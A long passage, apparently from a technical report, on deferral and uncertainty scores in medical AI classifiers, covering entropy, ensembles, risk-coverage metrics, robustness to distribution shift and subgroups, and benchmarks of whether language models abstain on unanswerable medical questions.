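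*The Fuzzy ROC* (Parmigiani, 2019) also starts from a maximum share of unclassified cases, but makes no assumption about how well clinicians will classify them. The method tries bands of increasing width around each point on the scale, up to that limit, and keeps the band that gives the highest AUC among the classified cases. It then calculates sensitivity and specificity twice, once as if an "oracle" classified every deferred case correctly and once as if a "saboteur" got every one wrong. For the band from 0.3 to 0.7 in the screening programme, sensitivity would be 95% with the oracle and 70% with the saboteur, and specificity would be 98% and 90% respectively. The band covers only 8% of participants but includes a quarter of the ill people, so the programme's sensitivity depends heavily on its clinicians.

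Parmigiani applied this to a gene-expression test that predicts how completely surgeons can remove an ovarian tumour. The test alone could not reach a sensitivity of 70% with a specificity of 80%. It came close when 20% of cases went to the oracle, but did little better than chance when the same cases went to the saboteur. These extremes are unrealistic, and Parmigiani suggests replacing them with known limits on how many deferred cases a human would classify correctly.

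When scores change, a hospital with limited staff also has to choose between keeping the thresholds fixed and letting the workload vary, or fixing the share of patients in each group and letting the thresholds move. Fixing only the deferral rate does not determine the thresholds, because many different score bands contain the same number of patients.

The earlier example with normally distributed scores and a band from 0 to 2 shows the difference. When 10% of patients are ill, the classifier calls the lowest-scoring 45.2% of patients negative and the highest-scoring 7.0% positive, and defers the rest.

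| Change | Sensitivity, fixed thresholds | Deferral rate, fixed thresholds | Sensitivity, fixed shares | Deferral rate, fixed shares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93.0% | 47.7% | 93.0% | 47.7% |
| Every score falls by 0.3 | 89.8% | 39.2% | 93.0% | 47.7% |
| Prevalence doubles to 20% | 93.0% | 47.7% | 90.4% | 47.7% |

Fixed shares have the same strength and weakness as realigning scores by percentile. They fully correct a uniform shift in scores. But when more patients are ill, they raise both thresholds, so some ill patients who would have gone to a clinician get a negative call. Fixed shares also make a patient's result depend on who else attended that week, which is a particular problem in a small clinic.

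An advantage of fixed thresholds is that changes in workload can help reveal changes in scores or prevalence. In this example, the fall in scores reduces the share of automatic positive calls from 7.0% to 4.8% and lowers the deferral rate. Doubling prevalence raises the share of positive calls to 11.8% and leaves the deferral rate unchanged. A hospital that keeps some reading time in reserve can hold its thresholds steady, monitor both rates and investigate a change before adjusting either threshold.

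## How uncertainty is measured and how well it picks out errors in benchmark tests

The deferral bands discussed so far use the classifier's own score to choose which patients to defer. Researchers have proposed many other uncertainty scores. Some flag the same borderline patients as a deferral band, but others flag patients whose classifier scores are far from any threshold, and deferring those patients affects threshold dependence differently.

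### Top probability and entropy

Suppose a classifier gives patient A a 0.80 probability of having a disease, and the decision threshold is 0.5. One uncertainty score is 1 minus the probability of the more likely class, which for patient A is 1 − 0.80 = 0.20. Vazhentsev, Sviridov and colleagues compare 17 uncertainty scores in *Uncertainty-aware abstention in medical diagnosis based on medical texts* (2025) and note that this one needs almost no extra computation.

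Entropy measures how widely the probability is spread over the possible classes. With two classes and natural logarithms, the formula is:

entropy = −p × ln(p) − (1 − p) × ln(1 − p)

Patient A's entropy is 0.50, and the highest possible value is 0.69, at p = 0.5. Entropy is the same for p and 1 − p. Its slope, ln[(1 − p) ÷ p], is positive below 0.5 and negative above it, so entropy falls as the score moves away from 0.5 in either direction. Entropy therefore ranks patients in the same order as closeness to 0.5, and an entropy limit is equivalent to a deferral band centred on 0.5. For example, a limit of 0.611 defers exactly the patients who score between 0.3 and 0.7.

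This band is centred on 0.5 wherever the hospital sets its threshold. Suppose the hospital calls patients positive above 0.1, because it considers a missed disease nine times as bad as a false alarm. Patients who score 0.09 and 0.11 then get opposite results, but both have low entropy, so a limit of 0.611 defers neither of them. Deferring both would mean lowering the limit to about 0.30, which defers everyone from 0.09 to 0.91. When the threshold is low, as it usually is for a rare and serious disease, an entropy limit can fail to defer the patients closest to it. Calculating the band's edges from the harm of each outcome avoids this problem.

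With more than two classes, entropy and top probability can rank cases differently. If the most likely of four diagnoses has a probability of 0.6, entropy is 0.67 when one other diagnosis has the remaining 0.4, and 1.11 when the other three share the remaining 0.4 equally.

### Repeated passes and ensembles

Monte Carlo dropout runs the same image through one network many times, switching off a random set of its units each time. A deep ensemble runs the image once through each of several networks that started training from different random values. Both methods produce a list of scores for each patient. The table gives five scores each for patient A and two other patients.

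| Patient | Five scores | Average | Entropy of the average | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.95, 0.90, 0.85, 0.75, 0.55 | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.16 |
| B | 0.82, 0.81, 0.80, 0.79, 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.02 |
| C | 0.57, 0.56, 0.55, 0.54, 0.53 | 0.55 | 0.69 | 0.02 |

Ranking by entropy puts C first for deferral and places A and B equally. Ranking by standard deviation puts A first, although all five of A's scores are above the threshold and their average is well above it. Another common measure of disagreement, BALD, is the entropy of the average score minus the average of the five entropies. It is 0.061 for A and 0.001 for B.

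Under deferral by disagreement, patient C still gets an automatic positive call, which would become negative if C's scores fell by 0.06. This method can therefore remove errors without deferring the patients closest to the threshold. In practice the two rankings overlap, because scores that average close to 0 or 1 have little room to vary.

The separation is easier to see in a model that predicts a quantity. In *Radiological age assessment based on clavicle ossification in CT*, Wesp, Schachtner and colleagues (2024) trained 20 networks to estimate age from scans of the collarbone and used the standard deviation of the networks' estimates as the uncertainty score. If a court only needs to know whether somebody is over 18, an estimate of 26 with a wide spread may be safer than an estimate of 18.2 with a narrow one.

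Measuring disagreement between predictions takes a lot of computation. Dropout multiplies the computation for each patient by the number of passes, which Vazhentsev and colleagues consider a drawback in practice. An ensemble multiplies the training computation as well.

### Distance from the training data

A network converts an image into a long list of numbers before it produces a score. The Mahalanobis distance measures how far this list is from the average list for each class in the training data, allowing for how much the numbers normally vary and how they vary together. Suppose the list has only two numbers, which are unrelated. If an image's numbers are three standard deviations and one standard deviation from the average for ill patients, the squared distance is 9 + 1 = 10. If the same numbers are four and two standard deviations from the average for healthy patients, the squared distance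 is 16 + 4 = 20. The uncertainty score is the smaller value, 10, which is high because the average squared distance within a class is 2 when there are two numbers.

The method needs only one pass and some stored averages. It helps little with borderline patients, as with the filter for unfamiliar cases described earlier. Vazhentsev and colleagues therefore propose a hybrid score, HUQ-2, which ranks patients separately by top probability and by a distance score, squares the ranks so that a patient who is extreme on either one stands out, and takes their weighted sum. Choosing the weights requires additional patients with known diagnoses.

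### Models trained to defer

A developer can also train a second model to predict when the first one is wrong. In *DEGRE*, Nguyen Hong, Bach and colleagues train a small network, or gate, on images held back from the ensemble's training. The gate estimates the probability of error from the ensemble's top average probability and its "disagreement". However, disagreement here is the entropy of the averaged prediction, which is 0.50 for both A and B. In a two-class problem, this entropy adds no information beyond the top probability. The gate can then rank patients differently from the top probability only if errors do not become steadily rarer as confidence rises.

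Learning to defer also includes clinicians' decisions in the training data. For each patient, the model can answer "ill", "healthy" or "defer". Training penalizes it for a wrong answer and for deferring a patient whom the clinician misdiagnosed. Suppose the classifier has a 20% chance of being wrong about patient A and the same chance of being wrong about patient B, while clinicians are wrong about 30% of images like A's and 5% of images like B's. The model should then diagnose A itself and defer B. The other uncertainty scores cannot make this distinction because they contain no information about clinicians.

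The disadvantage is that the developer needs clinicians' answers for the training images. A model trained on one group of readers' answers may also defer the wrong cases to another group. In the glaucoma experiments described earlier, the deferral rates of such models were hard to control.

### The risk-coverage curve

A risk-coverage curve shows how selective risk changes with coverage. To draw one, a researcher sorts the cases from most to least certain and calculates the error rate for the first case, the first two, and so on. The table gives these error rates for a classifier that gets two of ten cases wrong. Uncertainty score X ranks the errors first and tenth, and score Y ranks them fifth and sixth.

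| Coverage | Selective risk with X | Selective risk with Y |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100% | 0% |
| 20% | 50% | 0% |
| 30% | 33% | 0% |
| 40% | 25% | 0% |
| 50% | 20% | 20% |
| 60% | 17% | 33% |
| 70% | 14% | 29% |
| 80% | 13% | 25% |
| 90% | 11% | 22% |
| 100% | 20% | 20% |
| Average | 30% | 15% |

The average of each column is the area under the curve, or AURC, and lower is better. A random order would give about 20%, the overall error rate, and a perfect order, with the errors ninth and tenth, would give 3%. Y has the lower AURC, but a hospital whose clinicians can read 20% of the cases would do better with X, which has a selective risk of 13% at 80% coverage, compared with 25% for Y. The AURC gives as much weight to very low coverages, which few hospitals would use, as to the coverages they would choose.

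Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*, trace the flaw to the denominator. Selective risk is a share of the decided cases, so one confident error has a large effect when there are few of them. In the example, an error ranked first adds 29 times as much to the area as an error ranked tenth. Traub and colleagues instead divide the number of undetected errors by all cases. The area under the new curve, the AUGRC, is the average rate of undetected errors:

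AUGRC = (1 − q) × a × (1 − a) + (1 − a)² ÷ 2

Here a is the classifier's accuracy, and q is the probability that a randomly chosen correct decision ranks as more certain than a randomly chosen error. For both X and Y, q is 0.5 and the AUGRC is 0.10.

The formula also shows that the new area still depends on both accuracy and the quality of the uncertainty score. Suppose one classifier gets nine of ten cases right and ranks its only error sixth in confidence, which is hardly better than chance. Another gets seven right and ranks its three errors last, which is perfect. Both have an AURC of 0.065 and an AUGRC of 0.045. Traub and colleagues want a measure that rewards both accuracy and good ranking, which makes sense for comparing complete systems. To find out whether an uncertainty score works, a reader needs q, or a comparison with random deferral at the same rate.

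The choice between AURC and AUGRC can change a study's conclusions. Traub and colleagues compared 13 uncertainty scores on six image datasets, and replacing AURC with AUGRC changed the top three on five of them. On a dataset of everyday images, AURC gave a better result to a method that was less accurate and ranked its predictions less well, because a few of the other method's 446 errors were very confident. The images with the most confident errors were ambiguous or mislabelled. Medical datasets with unreliable labels could produce the same distortion.

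*Deep learning-based genetic disease prediction with Monte Carlo (MC) dropout uncertainty estimation* presents an area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC) of 0.0662 as better than random deferral. But the overall error rate was 6.67%, so random deferral would give almost the same AURC, about 0.0667. Yet accuracy rose from 93.3% to at least 95% when the model kept its most confident 70% of predictions. If both results are correct, some of the most confident predictions must have been wrong.

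### How many errors the scores catch

Many benchmark tests use new cases from the same dataset as the training data. Alshamlan (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Selective Prediction in Brain-Tumour MRI Classification*, tested a model that classifies brain images as one of three kinds of tumour or as "no tumour". *Bayesian deep learning with selective inference for uncertainty-aware breast ultrasound classification* covers 117 ultrasound images, and *A Unified Information Bottleneck Framework for Multimodal Biomedical Machine Learning* uses entropy to defer cases in a breast cancer dataset. The table compares these three studies with the genetic disease study. Its last two columns are calculated from the coverage and the two accuracies.

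| Data | Coverage | Accuracy on all cases | Accuracy on decided cases | Share of errors deferred | Error rate on deferred cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brain MRI | 98.2% | 96.6% | 97.8% | 35% | 67% |
| Breast ultrasound | 62.4% | 93.2% | 97.3% | 75% | 14% |
| Breast cancer data | 70% | 78.7% | 88.6% | 63% | 44% |
| Genetic disease | 70% | 93.3% | at least 95% | at least 47% | at least 10% |

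All four uncertainty scores did better than random deferral, which would catch 30% of errors by deferring 30% of cases. The last column shows the model's error rate on the cases it deferred. Clinicians have to make fewer errors than this on the same cases for deferral to improve accuracy. In the ultrasound test, the classifier was wrong about six of the 44 images it deferred, so a radiologist who made more than six errors on them would increase the total number of errors. The brain MRI model deferred only 18 of 1,000 images and was wrong about 12 of them, but it was also wrong about 22 images that it did not defer.

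Alshamlan's rule deferred an image if the top probability was below 0.6 or the entropy was above 1.0. The entropy limit could add only a few cases, because with four classes the entropy cannot reach 1.0 when the top probability is above about 0.67. A perfect uncertainty score would have deferred 18 errors and left 16. The rule achieved about two thirds of that reduction (95% confidence interval 42% to 88%).

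This is encouraging but weak evidence. Alshamlan tested only one pair of limits and acknowledges that they may have been chosen by looking at the test images. The model's probabilities for each image no longer exist, so nobody can draw the risk-coverage curve. The dataset also has no patient identifiers, so images from one patient could be in both the training and test sets. The ultrasound study set its limits on separate validation data, which is a better design, but its test set contained only eight errors.

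### Chest X-rays and medical records with several findings

*A Novel Characterization of the Population Area Under the Risk Coverage Curve* (2024) points out that accuracy is a poor measure when one class is much rarer than another. A 2026 study in *Scientific Reports* therefore used balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity. *AI Refuses Unclear Chest X-Rays to Cut Errors* (Yesil, 2026) summarizes the study. The classifier looked for four conditions and calculated a separate entropy for each. It abstained on a condition when that condition's entropy exceeded a limit. The researchers set the limit either for all conditions together or for each one separately. On NIH ChestX-ray14, a large public dataset, balanced accuracy rose by 0.07 to 0.09 at 70% coverage, which reduced balanced error by 25% to 36%. The 95% confidence intervals excluded zero. The study also tested the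 method across datasets.

The gain is larger than in many of the other tests, but it is measured only on the decided cases. In the hypothetical screening programme, deferring scores from 0.3 to 0.7 raises balanced accuracy from 0.90 to 0.96. Sensitivity among the decided cases rises from 85% to 93% because 50 of the 200 ill people are deferred and so left out of the calculation. But the classifier itself now finds 140 of the 200, down from 170, and finding the 50 who were deferred depends on the clinicians.

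The coverage of 70% also refers to findings, not X-rays. A radiologist has to open an image if the classifier abstains on any of the four conditions. If it abstained on each condition for 30% of images, independently of the others, 76% of images would need a radiologist. The share would be lower if the abstentions overlapped on the same images, but it could not be below 30%.

Vazhentsev and colleagues had a related problem when predicting which of 50 diagnostic codes applied to a hospital stay. Deferring individual codes raised accuracy much more than deferring whole records. But F1, which combines sensitivity with positive predictive value, improved when they deferred about 10% of the code predictions and then dropped sharply at higher rates. The probabilities for the different codes were not well calibrated, so a single threshold removed too many correct positive predictions for some codes.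 A separate threshold for each condition, as in one version of the chest X-ray method, might avoid this.

### Whether the more expensive scores are worth it

The medical text study by Vazhentsev and colleagues gives the most direct comparison of uncertainty scores. In the table, 0 means cases are deferred at random and 1 means they are deferred in a perfect order, for deferral rates of up to 50%. The first dataset contains notes from 34,692 hospital patients, used to predict death, and the second contains the records of 1.1 million outpatients with 363 possible diagnoses. The other two consist of 557 essays and 190 written descriptions.

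| Uncertainty score | Deaths in hospital | Outpatient diagnoses | Depression in essays | Anxiety in descriptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top probability | 0.38 | 0.40 | 0.53 | −0.29 |
| Dropout, average probability | 0.48 | 0.44 | 0.43 | −0.28 |
| Dropout, variance | 0.49 | 0.28 | 0.37 | −0.16 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.37 | −0.06 | 0.10 | 0.11 |
| HUQ-2 with Mahalanobis distance | 0.47 | 0.40 | 0.50 | −0.16 |

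No score was best on every dataset. On the outpatient records, distance from the training data was no better than chance, while the hybrid score did as well as top probability. On the anxiety descriptions, top probability was worse than random deferral, so the model tended to be most confident when it was wrong. However, the results for the two small datasets have margins of error of about 0.1 to 0.3, so the differences between scores there may be due to chance.

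Dropout clearly helped in predicting deaths, but most of the improvement could come from a more reliable average rather than from disagreement between the repeated passes. Using the average of the passes, which in a two-class problem still gives a band around 0.5, raised the result from 0.38 to 0.48. Using their variance gave 0.49.

These data also illustrate that entropy and distance from 0.5 are equivalent when there are two classes. On all five of the study's two-class mental health datasets, top probability, entropy and the gap between the two probabilities gave identical results. For hospital deaths, also a two-class problem, top probability scored 0.38 and the other two scored −0.27. All three must rank patients identically if they are set up so that higher values mean more confidence, so a sign was probably reversed.

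Plain probabilities also did well outside diagnosis. *Uncertainty-Aware Single-Channel Surface EMG Classification for Low-Resource Hand Gesture Recognition* tested models that identify hand gestures from muscle signals. At 50% coverage, accuracy was 68.3% with an ordinary network, 68.3% with 30 dropout passes and 68.1% with an ensemble, each about 17 percentage points higher than at full coverage. With evidential deep learning, which trains one network to estimate the evidence for each class, accuracy fell from 51.0% at full coverage to 39.5% at 50% coverage, because the network was too confident about signals it misclassified.

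The gate in *DEGRE* produced the largest reported improvement. Across 12 datasets of X-rays, CT and MRI scans, Nguyen Hong and colleagues report that it reduced AURC by an average of 68.2% compared with ordinary ensemble confidence. Part of this improvement depends on very few errors. On head CT scans, for example, AURC fell from 0.033 to 0.009 with five networks. The reported percentages are consistent with a test set of 30 images. In a set that small, moving a single error from 12th to 25th place in the ranking from most to least confident would lower AURC by 0.025, which is about the whole difference. With the chosen limits, the gate's decisions were right for 26 of 28 scans, and the ordinary ensemble's for 23 of 25.

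A result on chest X-rays from a COVID-19 dataset is more useful for a hospital. With five networks, the gate deferred 4.3% of images and the ordinary ensemble deferred 9.5%, and both classified about 99.7% of the rest correctly. Their AURCs were almost equal, at 0.0008 and 0.0009, so the gate probably deferred fewer images because its threshold was better chosen. Choosing a better threshold does not require a second model.

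Models that answer in words need a different approach. *Hallucination filtering in radiology vision-language models using discrete semantic entropy* (2026) applies entropy to the meaning of the answers. The model answers the same question several times, a program groups answers with the same meaning, and entropy is high if the answers fall into many groups. With questions above an entropy limit of 0.3 excluded, accuracy rose from 51.7% to 76.3% for GPT-4o and from 54.8% to 63.8% for GPT-4.1, both older OpenAI models. Nearly a quarter of GPT-4o's remaining answers were still wrong. The method can't detect an error when a model gives the same wrong answer every time.

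An uncertainty score can look almost perfect when the test data resemble the training data. *Uncertainty-Aware Prediction Across Endoscopic Domains* tested a classifier of digestive tract images. Among the 25% of predictions with the highest confidence, all were correct when the researchers split the data at random, but only 85% were correct when the test images differed in resolution from the training images. Vazhentsev and colleagues caution that none of their uncertainty scores is guaranteed to be high when a prediction is wrong.

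### Coverage and threshold are separate tests

These benchmark results show how many errors deferral removes as coverage varies, but only with a fixed classification threshold. They do not show whether deferral would make sensitivity and specificity change less if the scores shifted. The mammogram recalculation by Mastrianni and colleagues comes closer by comparing three rule-out thresholds, but it does not compare uncertainty scores.

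A direct test would be to shift every score by several amounts, recalculate sensitivity and specificity with the clinicians' decisions included, and compare the changes with those under random deferral at the same rate. Moving only the classification threshold would not be enough. If the classifier defers everyone who scores between 0.3 and 0.7, moving the threshold from 0.5 to 0.6 changes no decisions, because clinicians already decide for every patient who scores between those thresholds. The results would look stable even though shifting the scores could change them. With deferral by disagreement, the same move would change patient C's result from positive to negative.

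## Stress tests with rare conditions, new hospitals and different patient groups

Most of the benchmark tests so far drew their cases from the same source as the training data and reported a single error rate across all cases. A classifier can do well on such a test and still defer the wrong patients when a disease is rare, the camera changes or a group of patients differs from the majority.

### Twenty-five conditions in intensive care

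Lechuga López, Shamout and Rudner (2026), in *An Empirical Analysis of Calibration and Selective Prediction*, trained models to predict which of 25 conditions intensive-care patients had, such as acute renal failure and coronary atherosclerosis. They used hospital records from MIMIC-IV paired with chest X-rays of the same patients. One model used only the records, one only the X-rays, and three (MedFuse, DrFuse and MeTra) combined the two in different ways. For each condition, a model abstained on the patients whose predictions had the highest entropy. The researchers lowered the entropy limit step by step and recalculated the AUC for the patients who remained.

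In the table, calibration error is the average gap between predicted and observed frequencies, in percentage points. The last three rows show attempts to repair MedFuse.

| Model | AUC, all patients | Average AUC as coverage falls | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Records only | 0.681 | 0.625 | 1.4 |
| X-rays only | 0.654 | 0.643 | 9.4 |
| DrFuse | 0.726 | 0.677 | 2.5 |
| MeTra | 0.707 | 0.661 | 2.3 |
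| MedFuse | 0.739 | 0.705 | 2.1 |
| MedFuse, temperature scaling | 0.739 | 0.705 | 2.0 |
| MedFuse, rare labels upweighted | 0.742 | 0.764 | 4.9 |
| MedFuse, group-aware priors | 0.743 | 0.729 | 8.3 |

For each of the five original models, the AUC was lower on average after abstention. It would have risen if abstention had removed the hard cases. MedFuse ranked patients best both before and after abstention, so combining records with X-rays helped, but not enough to make abstention useful. The AUC held steady or improved for some conditions, but for others it stayed near chance and varied widely between training runs.

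Lechuga López and colleagues blame calibration that differs between ill and healthy patients. MedFuse's calibration error was 49.2 points among patients who had the condition and 8.9 among those who did not. Its scores were too low for ill patients and too high for healthy ones, so the errors largely cancelled out and the overall calibration error was 2.1 points. The most extreme case was a group of upper respiratory diseases, where the error was 0.7 points overall but 92.1 among patients who had one of the diseases. In all three combined models, the conditions with the largest errors among ill patients did worst under abstention.

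### How misses survive deferral

Suppose, for example, that 50 of 1,000 patients have a rare condition and a classifier gives only four different scores.

| Score | Patients with the condition | Patients without it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 12 | 8 |
| 0.30 | 6 | 14 |
| 0.10 | 16 | 144 |
| 0.02 | 16 | 784 |

With a threshold of 0.5, the classifier finds 12 of the 50 ill patients, misses 38 and raises 8 false alarms. Entropy is highest for scores near 0.5, so the patients who score 0.60 go to clinicians first, then those at 0.30, then those at 0.10.

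| Scores deferred | Coverage | Selective risk | Ill patients given a negative call | AUC among decided cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 4.6% | 38 | 0.78 |
| 0.60 and 0.30 | 96% | 3.3% | 32 | 0.67 |
| 0.60, 0.30 and 0.10 | 80% | 2.0% | 16 | 0.50 |

Deferring the first 40 patients removes all 12 correct positive calls but leaves 32 of the 38 misses among the decided cases. All the remaining calls are negative, so sensitivity among the decided cases falls from 24% to zero, even though selective risk improves. Deferral still has some value, because 18 of the 40 deferred patients are ill. Clinicians who detect 90% of them would find about 16, four more than the classifier found alone, but they would not review the other 32 ill patients.

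The classifier in this example is perfectly calibrated, since each score in the table matches the share of patients with that score who are ill (60% of those who score 0.60, for example). Yet its calibration error would be 78 points among ill patients and 4 among healthy ones, because every ill patient's score is compared with a positive outcome. The pattern in the intensive-care data could therefore arise partly because some conditions are rare and hard to recognise, even if the probabilities are right for patients as a whole. The AUC can also fall without any miscalibration, because deferral by entropy removes the highest-scoring patients, whom the classifier separates best from the healthy.

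Temperature scaling recalibrates the scores without changing the order of the entropies, so it should not help if that is the mechanism, and it did not. Upweighting, which makes errors on rare positive labels count for more during training, produced the only version of MedFuse for which abstention raised the average AUC, although the overall calibration error more than doubled. Abstention probably helped because upweighting raises the scores for rare conditions, which moves the highest-scoring patients well above 0.5 and out of the uncertain zone.

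Lechuga López and colleagues describe the gains from upweighting as small, variable between conditions and rarely statistically significant, a less favourable assessment than these averages would suggest. Conditions with large errors among ill patients still did worst. Group-aware priors, a training method meant to help with under-represented groups, gave a smaller improvement. All these results come from one dataset and do not include what clinicians would have decided about the deferred patients.

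### New cameras and image resolutions

A model may also be given images unlike those in its training data. *Is Uncertainty Quantification a Viable Alternative to Learned Deferral?* used 101,442 retinal photographs, about 3% of which showed glaucoma. It compared two models that had learned when to defer with five methods that deferred based on an uncertainty score. The researchers expected the uncertainty scores to work better on unfamiliar images, because a learned deferral rule may depend on details of the training set.

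The learned models had trouble even with ordinary test photographs. Both deferred the right images at first, but one began to do worse after deferring about 15% of images and the other after about 40%. One had learned to defer mostly photographs showing glaucoma, whether or not it would have classified them correctly. With three of the uncertainty scores, including the plain output score, accuracy on the remaining photographs rose with the deferral rate, as intended. Monte Carlo dropout lowered accuracy at every deferral rate, although it had been one of the best scores when the task was predicting deaths in hospital.

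The researchers then blurred the test photographs or added noise. Blur changed little, but with noise only a Bayesian neural network and SWAG still behaved as expected. SWAG samples slightly different versions of one trained network and measures how much their predictions vary. One of the learned models got steadily worse the more it deferred. Blur and noise are milder than the changes a new clinic can bring. On photographs from a camera absent from the training data, no model classified glaucoma acceptably, so the researchers did not test deferral on them. A clinic with that camera would first need a different classifier.

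*Uncertainty-Aware Prediction Across Endoscopic Domains* trained a model on 837 images of the digestive tract that shared one resolution and tested it on 5,909 images with other resolutions. Compared with a random split of the images, the AUC fell from 0.994 to 0.723, so the model kept some ability to rank images, but sensitivity fell from 94.5% to 41.7%. Some of this decline may come from the small training set rather than the change in resolution.

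Deferring the least certain 75% of the images removed about 88% of the errors, compared with the 75% that random deferral would have removed. The published rates imply that roughly 220 errors remained in the quarter of images the model decided, about 200 of them missed abnormalities. Specificity in that quarter was 98.5% and sensitivity 61.1%. The model's negative calls there were therefore much less reliable than its positive calls, which were usually right.

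The change in resolution also made the old entropy limit unreliable. The average entropy of wrong answers fell from 0.51 with the random split to 0.41 with the new resolutions, while that of correct answers rose from 0.10 to 0.29. A hospital that kept the limit chosen on the original data would probably let through a larger share of the errors and defer more of the correct answers. Recalibration on a sample of the new images cut the calibration error from 17 percentage points to 4 but did not change the AUC.

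Conformal thresholds lose their guarantee under such changes, and the loss can be hard to see. In the earlier example, ill patients' scores follow a bell curve with a mean of 2, healthy patients' scores follow one with a mean of 0, and 10% of patients are ill. A rule-out threshold of about 0.36 misses 5% of ill patients.

| Change | Ill patients missed | All patients ruled out |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5% | 58% |
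| Every score falls by 0.3 | 9% | 68% |
| Only ill patients' scores fall, by 1 | 26% | 60% |

The uniform shift nearly doubles the miss rate and is easy to notice, because the classifier suddenly rules out many more patients. In the last row, the miss rate is five times what the hospital set, but the workload hardly changes. The conformal calculation does not reveal either problem because it uses only the original patients' scores.

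### When deferral helps some patients more than others

Jones and colleagues proved that abstention can lower accuracy in a group where the classifier is usually wrong. The accuracy gap between two groups can also widen while accuracy rises in both. Suppose the margins they study (confidence, made negative when the answer is wrong) are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 and a mean of 1 in a large group of patients and 0.2 in a small one. The classifier abstains whenever its confidence is below 1.

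| Group | Accuracy, all cases | Accuracy, decided cases | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large | 84% | 96% | 52% |
| Small | 58% | 65% | 33% |

The gap grows from 26 to 31 percentage points. Clinicians also make two thirds of the decisions for patients in the small group, compared with about half in the large group. This helps patients in the small group if the clinicians are good and quick, but disadvantages them if deferral means waiting weeks for another appointment. If the large group makes up most of the patients, overall accuracy will still look excellent.

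In the endoscopy images, certainty depended strongly on the disease. Average entropy was 0.54 for the mildest grade of ulcerative colitis, 0.32 for polyps and 0.08 for severe inflammation of the oesophagus. An entropy limit would therefore send mild colitis to specialists first. The researchers consider this desirable because experts also disagree about mild colitis, but high accuracy on the images the model decides is then mostly evidence about other conditions. In the same study's throat images, the AUC was 0.79 for patients with white patches on the vocal folds and 0.85 for those without. The groups had only 26 and 47 patients, so the difference may be due to chance.

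Age can also affect which patients are deferred. If DRISTi, one of the retinal systems compared in London, ruled out disease without a human check, graders would have to check two thirds of healthy visits by patients aged 75 and over because of false alarms, compared with a quarter of those by patients aged 30 to 44. These false-alarm rates do not show in which age group the system missed more disease.

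A conformal limit on the error rate holds only on average across all patients, so protecting a small group requires a separate threshold for that group. Small groups often have too few confirmed cases to set one.

### Whether language models hold back

Language models that answer medical questions have a similar problem, because they can produce a fluent diagnosis from almost any input. On MedQA, a set of questions in the style of US medical licensing exams, the best models score above 96%. Vals AI's *MedQA* (2026), a public ranking, no longer adds new models because the scores no longer distinguish between them.

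In *Quantifying and Mitigating Premature Closure in Frontier LLMs*, Handler, Bedi and Shah (2026) removed the correct option from 250 MedQA questions and told five models to abstain if no option was right. They also gave the models 861 open questions from patients and clinicians, and 191 that physicians wrote to provoke unsafe answers. The table gives the share of questions on which a model answered when it should have held back, or gave advice the situation did not justify.

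| Model | MedQA, no correct option | The same, with a safety prompt | Open questions | Provocative questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 64% | 42% | 21% | 74% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 81% | 65% | 25% | 59% |
| Grok 3 | 75% | 29% | 24% | 90% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 55% | 48% | 34% | 77% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 78% | 53% | 45% | 91% |

The safety prompt, which told the models to abstain or ask when unsure, helped all five models. Grok 3 improved most, but it also got more of the answerable questions wrong. The other four lost only about one percentage point of accuracy on those questions. Grok 3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek R1 date from 2025, and newer versions have since replaced all five models.

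The models responded more reliably to signs of danger than to missing information. When a question lacked important details, they answered too soon in 5% to 36% of cases if it described an urgent problem and in 73% to 96% if it sounded harmless. Other language models graded the open answers, so these rates are less certain than those for the exam questions.

Machcha, Yerra and colleagues introduced a test called MedAbstain in *Knowing When to Abstain* (2026). They had GPT-4.1-mini delete the key facts from exam questions and sometimes added an option to abstain. They tested models including GPT-4.1, from April 2025, and several from the Qwen family. Adding the option to the list of answers raised the models' uncertainty much more than deleting the facts did. Letting Qwen models reason at length made them slightly less likely to abstain.

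Human reviewers checked a sample of the shortened questions. A model abstained on only 13% of those where the reviewers thought it should, although 71% of its abstentions were justified. The 13% is a rough estimate, because the published percentages are consistent with a sample of 49 questions in which the model abstained on 5 of the 38 that called for it. *LLMs (Almost) Never Abstain Under Medical Uncertainty* (Cocchieri, Ragazzi and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result on a larger benchmark, MedQAbstain. Leading models rarely abstained even when the researchers hid the question and showed only the answers.

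Models that also read images have been no better at signalling their errors. *Answer, Clarify, or Abstain*, presented at the ICML conference in 2026, tested four medical models on chest X-rays, CT scans and retinal photographs. When the researchers corrupted the image or the text, or paired an image with the wrong text, accuracy fell sharply and entropy was only weakly related to whether an answer was right. A small extra network that reads the model's internal values separated right from wrong answers better, with an AUC up to six to eight percentage points higher than entropy's. Adapting this network took fewer than 500 labelled examples, which a hospital could plausibly collect. The researchers also let the models ask for a better input instead of abstaining.

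A model can even be more confident in answers that do not depend on the image. In *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image* (2026), researchers covered the part of an X-ray that showed the finding and recorded which correct answers changed. Every model that used the image was on average less confident in the correct answers that depended on the covered area than in those that did not. A confidence threshold would therefore tend to defer answers based on the visible finding and keep those the model could give without it.

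Tests of newer models show uneven progress. RadLE 2.0, from Ashoka University in India, gave 16 models 200 radiology cases and allowed them to answer "I don't know". A confident error lost as many points as a confident correct answer earned. According to The Decoder's *AI chatbots reading X-rays can be dangerously confident even when they're wrong*, radiologists scored 989 of 2,000 points and the best model, Claude Fable 5, scored 758. Gemini 3 Pro was right most often, but Muse Spark 1.1 was best at deferring cases, so accuracy alone would not identify the safest model for deferral. Several models would have scored higher if they had abstained more often.

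Cortico Health Technologies' *MedSafe-Dx v0.3* (2026) tests whether models escalate dangerous cases. The top scorer, Claude Opus 5.5, missed 1.9% of serious cases and escalated 27.7% of benign ones. This fits the finding that models respond well to explicit danger signs. But the patients were synthetic, and the company, which sells clinical software, left out cases where the right decision was unclear. Those cases were harder for the models, and they are where abstention matters most.

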